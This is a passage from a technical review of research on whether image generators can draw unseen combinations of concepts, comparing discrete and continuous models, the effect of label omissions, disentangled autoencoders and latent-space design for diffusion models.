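Farid and colleagues also tested other explanations for MaskGIT's failure. They varied its depth, learning rate, batch size and length of training, but no setting fixed the failure at level 2. Filling in cells in random order lowered average accuracy on new combinations from 39.5% to 28.8%. They also trained two models, one discrete and one continuous, that generate one cell at a time in a fixed order. The discrete model reached 6.2% at level 2 and the continuous one 46.9%. So the gap between discrete and continuous models isn't limited to MaskGIT, although 46.9% is still far from DiT's score.

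The difference between DiT and MaskGIT is less stark on richer data. On Shapes3D, which has 240 combinations of colour, shape and size, DiT scored 100% on every group and MaskGIT still scored 30% on the most novel one. On CelebA's photographs of faces, the factors were gender, hair colour and smiling. Farid and colleagues generated 100 faces with the level-2 combination and found the most similar real photograph for each. That photograph had the right combination for 27 of DiT's faces and 21 of MaskGIT's, a difference that could easily be chance. The models differ more clearly in FID, which rose from 110 on trained combinations to 119 on new ones for DiT, and from 114 to 162 for MaskGIT.

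The most realistic test used driving videos from Tokyo. The training set had no right turns by day and no left turns by night. The models continued each video from seven frames, without labels. The DiT version's continuations most resembled real footage of the correct kind 47% of the time for right turns by day and 43% for left turns by night. The MaskGIT version scored 18% and 14%, close to the 17% expected by chance. When the correct continuation was a left turn by night, 56% of its videos looked most like right turns by night. But its videos were also much less realistic for combinations in the training set, so lower overall quality may explain part of the gap.

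Farid and colleagues speculate that continuity matters because an objective that strongly favours one correct category makes it harder for the network to keep the factors separate between label and output. Another possible explanation is based on the grid, where every triangle in the training data is red. If the codebook has a code for a blue slanted edge, that code is never the right answer in training, so the model learns to avoid it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because MaskGIT can be improved without changing its codes.

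### A continuous target inside the discrete model

The repair that Farid and colleagues tried is an extra objective in the style of JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. At chosen layers, a small network takes MaskGIT's activations for one region of the picture and predicts its activations for another. The penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the activations of a slowly updated copy of the model. Training minimizes

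$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MaskGIT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. MaskGIT still outputs codes, but some of its inner layers now have a continuous target.

Level-2 accuracy improved on both the shapes and the synthetic videos but remained below DiT's. The choice of layers made a large difference. On the videos, the best accuracy for the held-out combination, a large red cube, was 26% to 28% when the objective was applied at one layer and up to 56% when it was applied at three.

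The factors also became more separate inside the network. Farid and colleagues located the neurons that matter for colour by comparing combinations that differ only in colour, then switched those neurons off. In the repaired model, this lowered level-2 accuracy by 38 percentage points on combinations where colour varied and by 5 where shape varied. Switching off the shape neurons lowered it by 41 points where shape varied and by 6 where colour varied. In ordinary MaskGIT, all four drops were between 14 and 18 points.

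In this experiment, separation and composition improved together, which is some evidence against the view that separated parts make a model less flexible. But the neurons developed their separate roles during training without being assigned them, and the researchers had to search for those roles afterwards. The experiment also doesn't establish that separation caused the better combinations. Studies that supply separated factors as inputs test that more directly.

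### Exceptions in both directions

A model with discrete outputs can combine concepts well if the sampling program does the combining. Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction*, ran a masked model of MaskGIT's kind once for each condition $c_i$ and once with no condition, then multiplied the results:

$$P(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x \mid c_i)}{P(x)}$$

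The formula assumes that the conditions are independent once the picture is fixed. In one test, each condition gave the position of an object in a simple rendered scene. With three conditions, the error rate was 4.96%, against 68.64% for the best earlier method. The model also drew scenes with six to eight objects after training on scenes with at most five. But when the conditions were relations between objects, the error rate with three conditions was still 85.7%.

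This method only works if the request has already been split into parts, as it is in a structured caption. Splitting the request also helps continuous models. In *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw pairs of handwritten digits and kept some pairs out of training. Handling the left and right digits separately reduced the errors in 2,400 pictures from 323 to 171 for a diffusion model and from 158 to 99 for a flow-matching model.

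*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) argues that clever sampling often fails when pictures of the new combination would be very unlikely under each condition alone. The diffusion model then has to make predictions about inputs unlike its training data, and its errors there outweigh any gain from refining the sampling rule. The paper conjectures that in some such settings no technique applied after training can work efficiently.

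Continuous output isn't sufficient for composition, either. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier successes mostly involved single objects and continuous factor values, which cover the space of combinations densely. They trained a diffusion transformer on scenes with several objects, using ten values for each factor, and held out more and more of the hundred possible pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as more were held out, even with 100,000 training pictures. It fell least for matching colours to objects, more for counting, and most for spatial relations. The model confused purple with red or blue and miscounted by one, but its errors about direction had no clear pattern. The labels also gave only categories, without exact hues or angles, which may have contributed to these failures.

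### What happens when labels leave things out

Farid and colleagues tested the effect of labels on DiT. Their fullest labels gave hue and size as exact numbers. Rounding these to "red" or "blue" and "large" or "small" made new combinations less reliable, and some failed. In another version, they dropped each factor from the label with 10% probability, so about 27% of pictures had an incomplete label. Several new combinations then failed completely. Rounding and dropping together did the most damage. The requests at generation time were always complete, so the harm came from training.

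They got a similar result when they replaced the factor values with sentences, encoded by CLIP. The table gives DiT's accuracy in per cent:

| Labels during training | Trained | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| Text with some factors omitted | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |

Text also lowered accuracy on the trained combinations, so part of that loss is unrelated to combining concepts. The effect of omitting factors is easier to interpret because accuracy at level 2 fell almost to zero while accuracy on trained combinations didn't fall.

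The grid suggests why. Every triangle in the training data is large and red, so if a label gives only "large triangle", the model is rewarded for learning that triangles are red. If every label states the colour, the model can attribute the red to the word "red". This fits the typical failure that Farid and colleagues report, in which the model drew a large red triangle when the label specified a blue one.

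Some omissions from the labels are harmless. Park and colleagues placed their shapes at random and never labelled the position, yet their models learned the new combination. Position was unrelated to the labelled factors, so leaving it out did not mislead the models.

### Readable input, continuous output

The finding about labels favours detailed, readable descriptions as the generator's input. The finding about continuity seems to count against readable symbols only in what the generator has to predict, so the two are compatible. DiT with explicit factor values, which combined factors better than anything else in the study, takes input that anyone can read and predicts unrounded numbers.

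Premise 2 therefore looks too broad. Training was free to shape the inner layers of both DiT and MaskGIT, so that freedom can't explain why one combined factors and the other didn't. The constraint that hurt MaskGIT was on its output, and it didn't make that output readable. MaskGIT's codes are learned and have no labels, so nobody can tell from a code number that a patch is blue.

A generator that must itself output discrete symbols may still have this disadvantage, and most readable representations are made of discrete symbols. But words divide up a picture differently from codes. A caption has separate words for "blue" and "triangle", so a new pairing needs no new symbol, whereas a single code may fix both the colour and the outline of a patch. MaskGIT's failure is therefore weak evidence about how well a model could compose a caption or a layout.

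The results for DiT also indicate that a readable description should give colour and size as exact numbers, which worked better than words. A structured caption has room for both. No caption can cover everything in a photograph, but the experiments suggest that the most important gaps are details that captions mention inconsistently. If captions always mention snow but only sometimes mention the winter coats that come with it, a model may learn to put coats in every snowy scene, even when the prompt asks for swimsuits.

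## Whether separated factors make a model better at new combinations

Disentangled autoencoders have not reliably drawn new combinations of factors. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that the apparent support from some early experiments was not robust and did not extend to harder tests. Many researchers had expected these models to succeed because, if separation is what lets a model combine factors, a generator that starts from perfectly separated factors should draw new combinations correctly.

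Later experiments mostly found that how well a model separates factors is unrelated to how well it combines them in new ways. Separating the latents doesn't seem to make a model more or less flexible, which fits neither side of the argument about a trade-off. Some constraints on the decoder do help with new combinations, and the way unconstrained decoders fail suggests why.

### Squares on the right

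Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained autoencoders on dSprites, the white shapes on a black background described earlier, and left different amounts out of the training data:

| Missing from training | Could the models rebuild it? |
|---|---|
| Small ellipses in one corner, at certain angles | yes |
| All squares on the right half | no |
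| All shapes on the right half | no |

Only the second row is a demanding test of composition. The model has seen squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on both sides, so to produce a square on the right it must combine a familiar shape with a familiar position. In the first row, the training data contains pictures so similar to the missing ones that a model can succeed by interpolation. In the third, the model has seen no shapes on the right, so it has no examples of that position to recombine.

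The models were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and the related FactorVAE, and their disentanglement scores varied widely. Models with higher scores passed the same tests as those with lower scores, but made different kinds of mistakes. When the missing square should have appeared on the right, the entangled models tended to draw a vague blob in the correct place, while the disentangled ones drew whichever familiar shape looked most like a square there.

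Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of every factor. This is a cleaner test because the decoder's input is perfectly disentangled by construction and does not include the picture to be drawn. The decoder also failed to draw squares on the right. It failed in the same way on 3DShapes, the dataset of coloured rooms, where the missing combination was an oblong in certain colours.

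The decoder might not have learned to recombine factors because its training only rewarded copying. So the researchers devised a task that required recombination. The model received two pictures and an instruction, such as to take the shape from the second picture and everything else from the first. It learned the task and separated its latents well. But its error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 50 on the training combinations and 346 on new ones when a whole range of combinations was missing from training.

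### Two places to fail

An autoencoder can get a new combination, such as a square on the right, wrong in two ways. The encoder may give it the latents of something else, or the decoder may draw the wrong picture from the correct latents. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls these encoder error and decoder error. The earlier study used a decoder without an encoder, so the failure there was purely a decoder error.

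To look for encoder errors, Montero and colleagues trained models on the two-picture task, picked ones with disentanglement scores typically above 0.95, and checked where the encoder placed the held-out pictures. On dSprites and 3DShapes, it shifted them towards the latents of combinations in the training data. The team then tested the encoder in isolation. They trained one encoder to predict a picture's true factor values, and another to work with a frozen decoder already trained on the complete data. Both failed on the held-out combinations, so repairing the decoder alone would not have been enough.

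However, the same kind of model succeeded when the missing pair was a warm floor colour with a cold wall colour. Floor and wall colour affect different pixels, so a model can learn each separately. Montero and colleagues call such factors non-interactive. Shape and position are interactive, because whether a given pixel is white depends on both. In the running example, the colours of the cube and the ball would be fairly easy to recombine, while the cube's shape and position would be hard.

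A model with separate discrete and continuous latents also failed, which counts against the explanation that shape is difficult because it takes a few unrelated values while position varies smoothly. A model built around symmetry transformations succeeded with floor and wall colours but failed with a pair of factors that interact.

### One spot requested, several drawn

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem to two factors and traced it through the layers of a network. The network receives a horizontal coordinate $x$ and a vertical coordinate $y$, and has to draw a single blurry spot at that position on an otherwise empty canvas of $N$ by $N$ pixels. Separate input units carry the two coordinates, so the input is exactly disentangled. The training data contains spots everywhere except in a large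 block in the middle, so every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ appears in the training data, but the pairs inside the block do not.

When Liang and colleagues asked for a spot in the centre, the network drew several spots, each in line with the requested column or row. It had in effect overlaid training pictures with the right $x$ on others with the right $y$. Changing how the coordinates were encoded made little difference. Some encodings let the network draw correct spots slightly inside the missing block, where the spots overlapped with the trained area, but none worked throughout the block.

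Liang and colleagues describe the behaviour with a rule for how similar the network treats two positions:

$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x\kappa_y$$

Here $\kappa_x$ is 1 if the two positions share a column and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_y$ does the same for rows. $K$ is 1 if the column *or* the row matches. Drawing one spot in the right place requires the column *and* the row to match, which corresponds to the product $\kappa_x\kappa_y$. The network had learned what each coordinate means separately but not how to combine them.

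To find out where the separation was lost, the researchers measured how each layer's activations respond to small changes in $x$ and $y$. Let $J_x$ be the list of changes in the activations when $x$ increases slightly, and $J_y$ the same for $y$. With $g_{xy}$ for the dot product of the two lists, and $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ for their squared lengths, the factorization score is

$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}$$

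The score ranges from 0.5, when the two coordinates change the activations in the same direction, to 1, when they change them in perpendicular directions. For example, if $J_x = (1, 0)$ and $J_y = (0.8, 0.6)$, the dot product is 0.8, both lengths are 1, and the score is 0.6.

The score started high and declined through the layers. It dropped more sharply when the network had only two input numbers and few layers, probably because each layer had to do more to expand the two numbers into a whole picture. The distortion was strong around the missing block. Liang and colleagues attribute this distortion to the gap in the training data, because the layers have to bend a complete grid of coordinates to fit a set of pictures with a hole in the middle.

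The task doesn't require this mixing. In a correct picture of a round spot away from the edges, moving the spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions, so the finished picture would score 1. The two factors are separate in the input and would be separate in a correct output, but the layers in between mix them.

### Drawing each factor on the canvas

Both remedies that Liang and colleagues found make the network draw each coordinate as a separate pattern on the canvas before combining the patterns. The natural pattern is a vertical stripe for a column and a horizontal stripe for a row. The spot belongs where the two stripes cross.

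The first remedy changes the architecture so that each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ gets its own $N$ by $N$ pattern. Two extra penalties during training push these patterns towards a simple structure built from a few shared rows and columns. The same architecture still failed in the missing region without the penalties. When they were added, stripes appeared in the patterns, and the network could draw spots even when the missing region was a corner, with no trained positions on the far side to interpolate from.

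The comparison between the versions bears on premise 2, that models compose well only when training is free to choose their representations. The version without penalties had the lowest error on trained positions and the highest on new ones. Adding one of the two penalties reduced the error on new positions only slightly, while adding the other reduced it a lot but raised the error on trained positions. Using both gave the lowest error on new positions and kept the error on trained ones low. In this small case, leaving training free to choose the representation made the model fit the training data slightly better but made it worse at combining what it had learned.

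The second remedy keeps the architecture unchanged and adds pictures of stripes to the training data, one for each column and one for each row. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross when given a new pair of coordinates. After the researchers added some ordinary spots from outside the missing region, the network drew proper spots inside that region.

This also reduced the data needed. To place 90% of its spots correctly, the network trained on spots alone needed a number of pictures that grew roughly with $N^3$. With stripes, it needed $2N$ stripes and about $7N$ spots, a total that grows in proportion to $N$. Doubling the width of the canvas would therefore multiply the required data by about eight without stripes and by two with them.

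A photographer's concepts don't have such convenient patterns. It's clear what a column looks like on its own, but much less clear what "glossy" or "evening light" looks like without an object or a scene. Liang and colleagues present the task as deliberately simple and do not claim that their remedies work everywhere.

The failures of these small decoders seem to conflict with the success of Farid and colleagues' diffusion transformer, which also received exact factor values. The experiments differ in the type of generator, the factors and the amount of missing data, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. Diffusion alone probably doesn't explain the transformer's success, since Liang and colleagues mention earlier work in which diffusion models also drew several spots when guided to a new position.

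### Which concepts a decoder can recombine

Montero and colleagues distinguished factors that interact from factors that don't. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) treats interaction as a matter of degree and proves what follows from this. It starts from the observation that parts of the same concept depend on each other in more complicated ways than parts of different concepts do. For example, a car can move without changing the street, but its front half can't move without its back half. Different concepts can still interact in simple ways, as when one object reflects another.

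In their model of how pictures arise, each concept is a group of latent numbers called a slot, and a function $f$ turns all the slots into a picture. They grade the interaction between two slots by the derivatives of $f$:

- With no interaction, no pixel depends on both slots.
- With first-order interaction, both slots can affect the same pixel, but their effects simply add up. The derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial z_i\,\partial z_j$ is zero for any $z_i$ in one slot and $z_j$ in the other.
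- With second-order interaction, one slot can also change how strongly the other affects a pixel, but the third derivatives across slots are zero.

A function with interactions of at most order $n$ then has the form

$$f(z) = \sum_k f^k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha|\le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

The first sum draws each slot separately, using functions as complicated as necessary. The second adds products of up to $n$ numbers from different slots. For example, the redness of the cube times the shininess of the ball crudely approximates a reflection.

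This restriction is what makes new combinations predictable. In the simplest case, effects only add up. Suppose that the training data shows a red cube with a blue ball, a green cube with a blue ball, and a red cube with a yellow ball, all in the same places and without reflections. Writing $P$ for the array of pixels, the unseen picture follows by arithmetic:

$$P(\text{green}, \text{yellow}) = P(\text{green}, \text{blue}) + P(\text{red}, \text{yellow}) - P(\text{red}, \text{blue})$$

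The calculation is longer for products of limited degree, but the principle is similar, because a polynomial's values in a small region determine its values everywhere if its degree is known.

Applying the same arithmetic to the row and column of a single spot produces one spot in the right column, another in the right row, and a dark spot where both are wrong. This is close to the mistake that Liang and colleagues observed. A pixel's brightness depends on a product of two curves, one for the column and one for the row, and this product is not a low-degree polynomial. In the terms of Brady and colleagues, the two coordinates belong to the same concept, and their theory guarantees composition only between concepts.

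They prove two theorems, each for interactions up to second order. The first, on disentanglement, assumes that $f$ is smooth and invertible, that its derivatives meet a technical condition, that interactions within each concept are of a higher order than those between concepts, and that the training data covers a suitably connected range of combinations. Under these assumptions, an invertible model that limits the interactions between its own slots in the same way must recover the true concepts, up to their order and a relabelling of the values inside each. If the model split the car into two slots, the complicated dependence between the car's halves would become an interaction between slots and exceed the limit.

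The second theorem gives conditions for composition. If the model has separated the concepts on the training data, and both the model and the true $f$ obey the limit on unseen combinations too, then the model is also right on every new combination of familiar concepts. The theorem therefore requires a restriction on the decoder as well as separation, which agrees with Montero and colleagues' finding that a decoder with perfect inputs can fail.

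For real networks, Brady and colleagues use penalties that only approximate the theory. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interact}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the last is the VAE's usual penalty on information in the latents. The middle term is a penalty that applies when a pixel's attention in the decoder is spread over more than one slot. For each pixel, it sums the products of the attention shares over all pairs of slots. An equal split between two slots gives a penalty of 0.25, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.09, and attention to a single slot gives zero.

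They tested this on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with two to six objects that cast shadows and reflect one another. One score, which measures how far each pixel depends on a single slot, rose from 54.8% without penalties to 83.8% with both. The information penalty alone gave 80.3% and the interaction penalty alone 51.6%, so most of the improvement came from limiting the latents. A more rigid decoder, which draws every slot separately and then merges the results, scored 95.3% but could not draw the reflections. This bears on premise 3 because the interaction penalty discourages slots from interacting but, unlike the rigid decoder, still allows reflections.

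### Recognising animals in new places

*Interaction Asymmetry* measured only whether the model separated objects. In a later paper, *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model can recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a known animal and a known background that it hasn't seen together. They compare encoders that map pictures directly to latents with methods they call generative, which obtain the latents by inverting a decoder.

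Their theory helps explain why the encoders of Montero and colleagues failed even with a perfect decoder. The restriction on a decoder concerns how its latent slots interact. A designer knows where the slots are, even for combinations missing from the data, and so can impose the restriction everywhere. The matching restriction on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of real pictures within the much larger space of possible pixel arrays, and nobody knows that shape in advance for unseen combinations. Brady and colleagues prove that when pixels greatly outnumber latents, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given picture can take almost any values, so there is no general rule to build in.

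A good decoder can still help an encoder in two ways. Generative replay shuffles slots between pictures, decodes the new combinations into pictures, and trains the encoder on them. Search starts with the encoder's estimate of a picture's latents and adjusts them step by step until the decoder's output matches the picture.

The researchers tested the models on PUG, a set of photorealistic rendered images with 32 kinds of animal and 10 backgrounds. All the models recognised trained combinations with about 99.8% accuracy. On new pairings of animal and background, encoders with little or no pretraining did poorly, but large-scale pretraining or extra labels improved the results. Replay raised accuracy substantially for every type of encoder without extra real data, and search raised it further. Search also helped on new pairings of animal and texture, but replay was impossible there because each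 slot held an animal together with its texture.

When the new combination was just two animals that had never appeared together, even the plain encoders were nearly perfect. The animals never overlapped in these pictures, so they didn't interact. Montero and colleagues found the same pattern with floors and walls.

These results measure recognition, so the quality of the decoder's images matters only indirectly. But replay could hardly have helped if the decoder had drawn the new combinations badly. The decoder used the attention penalty from the earlier paper, so here a constrained decoder did extend what the whole system could do. The evidence is limited to one or two animals in a simple setting, and the theory covers only pictures whose concepts interact in the restricted way. The theory's smooth functions seem poorly suited to occlusion, where one object abruptly hides part of another.

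### A module for changing concepts

The constraints so far have restricted how the decoder draws. In *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations* (2025, revised April 2026), Markham, Hirsch and colleagues leave the encoder and decoder unrestricted and insert a small "context module" in front of the decoder. They aim to show that, contrary to the conventional view, structured latents don't require a less expressive model. They seek disentanglement in the looser sense that each concept can be controlled separately, so a concept may take up several numbers.

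The module depends on training data that is divided into sets. One set of pictures, the observational context, shows the ordinary range of variation. Each concept also has its own set, in which only that concept has been changed. The model is given a label for each picture's set. No training picture has two changed concepts.

Three layers lead from random noise to the input that the decoder expects:

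1. The expressive layer turns standard Gaussian noise into a separate source of variation $\varepsilon_j$ for each concept. These sources need not be Gaussian.
2. The intervention layer mixes the sources into concept values $c_j$. It has one version for the observational context and a modified version for each changed concept.
3. The representation layer maps the concept values linearly to the embedding $e$, which goes to the decoder.

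The second layer does most of the work. Suppose that $c_1$ is the colour of an object and $c_2$ the colour of the background, and that in ordinary pictures the background partly follows the object:

$$c_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad c_2 = 0.5\,c_1 + \varepsilon_2 = 0.5\,\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

To change only the background, the module removes the $0.5\,\varepsilon_1$ term and replaces $\varepsilon_2$ with a new source, which it has learned from the pictures with changed backgrounds. To change the object, it replaces $\varepsilon_1$. Making both replacements together gives a combination that never occurred in training. In practice, training finds all these numbers, and nobody has to specify in advance which concepts influence which.

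Markham and colleagues support the design with an identifiability theorem, meaning a proof that the data determine the answer. It assumes that:

- the picture is a differentiable function of the embedding, and different embeddings give different pictures;
- each concept is a linear function of the embedding, plus Gaussian noise, and the directions involved are linearly independent;
- the concepts influence one another linearly and without loops;
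- there is a set of pictures for a change to each single concept, and the concepts and changes are varied enough to tell the directions apart.

The pictures then determine the concepts and their joint distribution, up to order, shift and scale. The theorem does not directly show whether a decoder will draw two changes together correctly. The researchers state that their experiments clearly violate its assumptions and that the module only approximates the model in the proof. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect the method to find the right concepts, while the evidence for composition has to come from the experiments.

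### Results on held-out pairs

The most informative tests used quad, a set of simple images the researchers made for them. Each image has four coloured quarters and an object in the middle. Six properties each had their own context: the colours of the four quarters, and the object's size and angle. The quarters were ordinarily shades of green, yellow and red, but in the context for one quarter, that quarter alone was blue, purple or magenta. The module then had to generate pictures with, for instance, two quarters in these new colours.

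The second data set in the table below is 3DIdent, which shows a rendered object under coloured light. Its contexts change the colour of the object, the background or the spotlight. For new pairs, the table gives the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares generated pictures with real held-out ones by projecting both sets onto many random directions. Reconstruction loss is in bits per dimension. Lower is better for both measures.

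| Model | quad: new pairs | quad: reconstruction | 3DIdent: new pairs | 3DIdent: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all pictures pooled | 0.248 | 0.446 | 0.056 | 0.559 |
| With module, trained together | 0.081 | 0.519 | 0.051 | 0.528 |
| With module, original model frozen | 0.132 | 0.559 | 0.063 | 0.609 |
| With module, contexts pooled | 0.306 | 0.840 | 0.068 | 0.516 |

On quad, the module reduced the distance for new pairs by two thirds. It also increased the reconstruction loss by 16%, although Markham and colleagues report no visible difference in sample quality with and without it. In a second version of quad, where the properties influence one another, the distance fell by less, from 0.212 to 0.127, and the loss rose by 11%. The β-VAE encourages separation by tightening the limit on latent information, but raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 4 worsened both reconstruction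 and the results for new pairs.

The gain on 3DIdent is much less certain. The distance fell only from 0.056 to 0.051, and the researchers trained each of these larger models only once, so chance could explain the difference. The version with a frozen original model did slightly worse than the original on new pairs. A third data set, of altered handwritten digits, has no real pictures of combined changes for comparison.

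Part of the improvement on quad also comes from having inputs that control the concepts. The original model has no such inputs, so users can't specify two blue quarters, and it produces pictures like those in the pooled data. A conditional generator with the factor values as labels, like the kind Farid and colleagues tested, would be a stronger baseline, but Markham and colleagues did not include one.

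### How far labels and small pictures limit the conclusion

The model in the last row of the table had the module and all the same pictures, but no information about which concept had changed in each. On quad, its new pairs were worse than those of the original model, so the extra layers did not help without the contexts. The contexts require a lot of data. For quad, the researchers used 50,000 pictures in each of seven contexts. A program can easily generate those, but a photographer could not take 50,000 pictures in which only the mood changes.

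The scheme also covers only the concepts that somebody has chosen. In quad, the central object's colour and shape vary in every context and have no context of their own. The decoder receives information only through the concept vectors, so vectors meant for other concepts must also encode the object's colour and shape. The pictures can still include both properties, but a user can't control either one separately. This is manageable with two unnamed properties but might not be with the thousands in a photograph, where the module would need either very wide concept vectors or another way to pass the remaining detail to the decoder.

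There is therefore good evidence that no trade-off is necessary for small, synthetic pictures with a few labelled concepts, apart from somewhat worse reconstruction. The question remains open for large generators. But even the small cases are evidence against premise 2, which implies that imposing structure makes composition worse. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, and on quad, the right structure made it better. The constraints that helped governed how the decoder combined the factors, or how the model changed one factor while holding the others fixed. Separating the factors in one layer didn't help when the decoder was free to mix them again.

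## Latent spaces built for the model: learnability, fidelity and compression

Developers of large image generators want latents from which the decoder can rebuild a picture accurately, and which a diffusion model can learn to produce without an enormous training run. They seldom try to give each factor its own place in the latent space, and they rarely consider whether a person could read the latents.

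They do impose structure on the latent space, though, and measure its effect on full-sized generators. Their results are therefore relevant to premise 3, that imposing named parts removes or distorts information the model would have used.

### Why accurate latents can be hard to model

A generator often doesn't improve when its latents record pictures more accurately, and Dieleman explains why in *Generative modelling in latent space*. In a photograph of a dog in a field, viewers notice at once if the dog's eyes are slightly wrong, but they can't tell one arrangement of grass blades from another. An encoder that records every blade gives the diffusion model a lot of unpredictable detail to learn. A better encoder records only that there is grass, and the decoder makes up the blades.

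Compressing data further can make it harder for a neural network to use, even when no information is lost. The last stage of JPEG compression shortens a file losslessly by giving frequent patterns shorter codes. But a small change in the picture can then alter much of the compressed file, and the regularities that neural networks exploit disappear.

Designers control the capacity of a latent space by choosing how far the encoder shrinks the grid and how many numbers it keeps per cell. If they halve the grid's width and height and keep four times as many numbers per cell, the total stays the same, and reconstruction usually changes little. Changing the total greatly affects both reconstruction and ease of modelling. No measurement that takes little compute predicts the effect on modelling, so designers have to train large generators to find out.

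Dieleman also distinguishes *curating* a latent space, or choosing what information it keeps, from *shaping* it, or choosing how to represent that information. The information penalty central to the β-VAE has only a modest influence on today's autoencoders. Designers scale it down by several orders of magnitude because it ruins reconstruction at full strength, and what remains mostly keeps the latent values from growing too large.

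*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) gives a geometric reason for the conflict. A decoder rebuilds pictures most reliably when their latents lie far apart. But a diffusion model sometimes produces latents between those of similar training pictures, and if that region is empty, the result may resemble no real picture. When latents overlap, the points between them are more likely to decode to realistic pictures, but the decoder distinguishes the originals less reliably, as in the β-VAE.

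### Four latent spaces compared

In 2025, Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image generators, described the problem as a trade-off between three properties. *Learnability* is how easily a generative model learns to produce new latents. *Quality* is how faithfully the decoder reproduces the original picture. *Compression* is how much the encoder reduces the number of values.

To measure learnability, the company trained the same kind of diffusion transformer on each latent space with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It then computed gFID, the FID of 50,000 generated pictures. It measured reconstruction quality with LPIPS, PSNR and rFID. The first two compare each reconstruction with its original. LPIPS is the distance between the activations that a trained network produces for the two pictures, and PSNR expresses the squared pixel error in decibels. rFID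 is the FID of the reconstructions as a group, so it measures only how much they look like real photographs overall. Higher is better for PSNR, and lower is better for the other metrics.

| Latent space | Numbers per picture | gFID | LPIPS | PSNR | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 4,096 | 7.73 | 0.95 | 25.1 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1 | 16,384 | 10.13 | 0.34 | 31.1 | 0.18 |
| FLUX.2 | 32,768 | 3.70 | 0.27 | 31.5 | 0.11 |
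| RAE | 196,608 | 3.10 | 1.67 | 18.8 | 0.61 |

FLUX.1 has four times as many latents as Stable Diffusion and a weaker penalty on the information they hold. Its reconstructions are much better, but its latents are harder to learn. FLUX.2 has twice as many latents as FLUX.1 and reconstructs slightly better, yet its latents are easier to learn, with a gFID just over a third of FLUX.1's. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, attributes this to semantic regularization, an extra training objective that ties the latents to the content of the picture.

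The last row is a representation autoencoder, whose encoder comes from research on image recognition. It keeps as many numbers as a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has colour values, so it doesn't compress at all. Yet it reproduces pixels least accurately, with a PSNR that implies about 18 times the squared pixel error of FLUX.2. Its rFID is slightly better than Stable Diffusion's, so its pictures look real even where they differ from the originals.

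Black Forest Labs sells FLUX.2, but in its own comparison it ranked RAE first for learnability. The ranking depends on how noise levels are distributed during training. The company tried 15 distributions, and RAE with a poorly chosen one did worse than a well-tuned FLUX.2.

### Borrowing the space of a vision encoder

The design in that last row comes from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They froze DINOv2, a vision encoder that had learned from unlabelled pictures to give similar features to pictures with similar content, and trained only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. DINOv2 divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. The diffusion model learns to generate these numbers.

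Linear probing indicates how well such features separate pictures by content. Researchers train a classifier that can use only weighted sums of the features, then count how often it picks the right ImageNet category. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time with DINOv2's features and about 8% of the time with Stable Diffusion's latents.

At first, the better-sorted space was harder to model. A small diffusion transformer failed completely, and a large one reached an FID of 23.08, against 7.13 on Stable Diffusion's latents. Zheng and colleagues found that the small network was too narrow. Random noise fills all 768 dimensions of a cell, and a network that passes on fewer numbers per cell can't predict all of it. For training on a single picture, they proved that the average error can't fall below

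$$\frac{n-d}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents per cell and $d$ is the smaller width of the network. With a width of 384 the limit is 0.5, and the measured error was 0.52. A network of width 768 got it down to 0.02.

The large network's problem was the noise schedule. When a cell has many numbers, a given amount of noise hides less of the picture, so training has to spend more time at high noise levels. This change lowered the FID from 23.08 to 4.81. Training the decoder on slightly noisy features lowered it further to 4.28 but made reconstruction a little worse. The resulting model trained 47 times faster than a comparable one on ordinary latents. Adding a wide module to predict the noise and training for longer lowered the FID to 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's prediction and a weaker one.

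The most useful control for premise 3 replaced the features with raw pixels. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values, the same number as a DINOv2 patch. After 80 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, the wide model scored 30.56 on pixels and 2.16 on DINOv2's features, where lower is better. The generator did far better with the features because they were better organized, even though they had lost much of the fine detail that the pixels kept.

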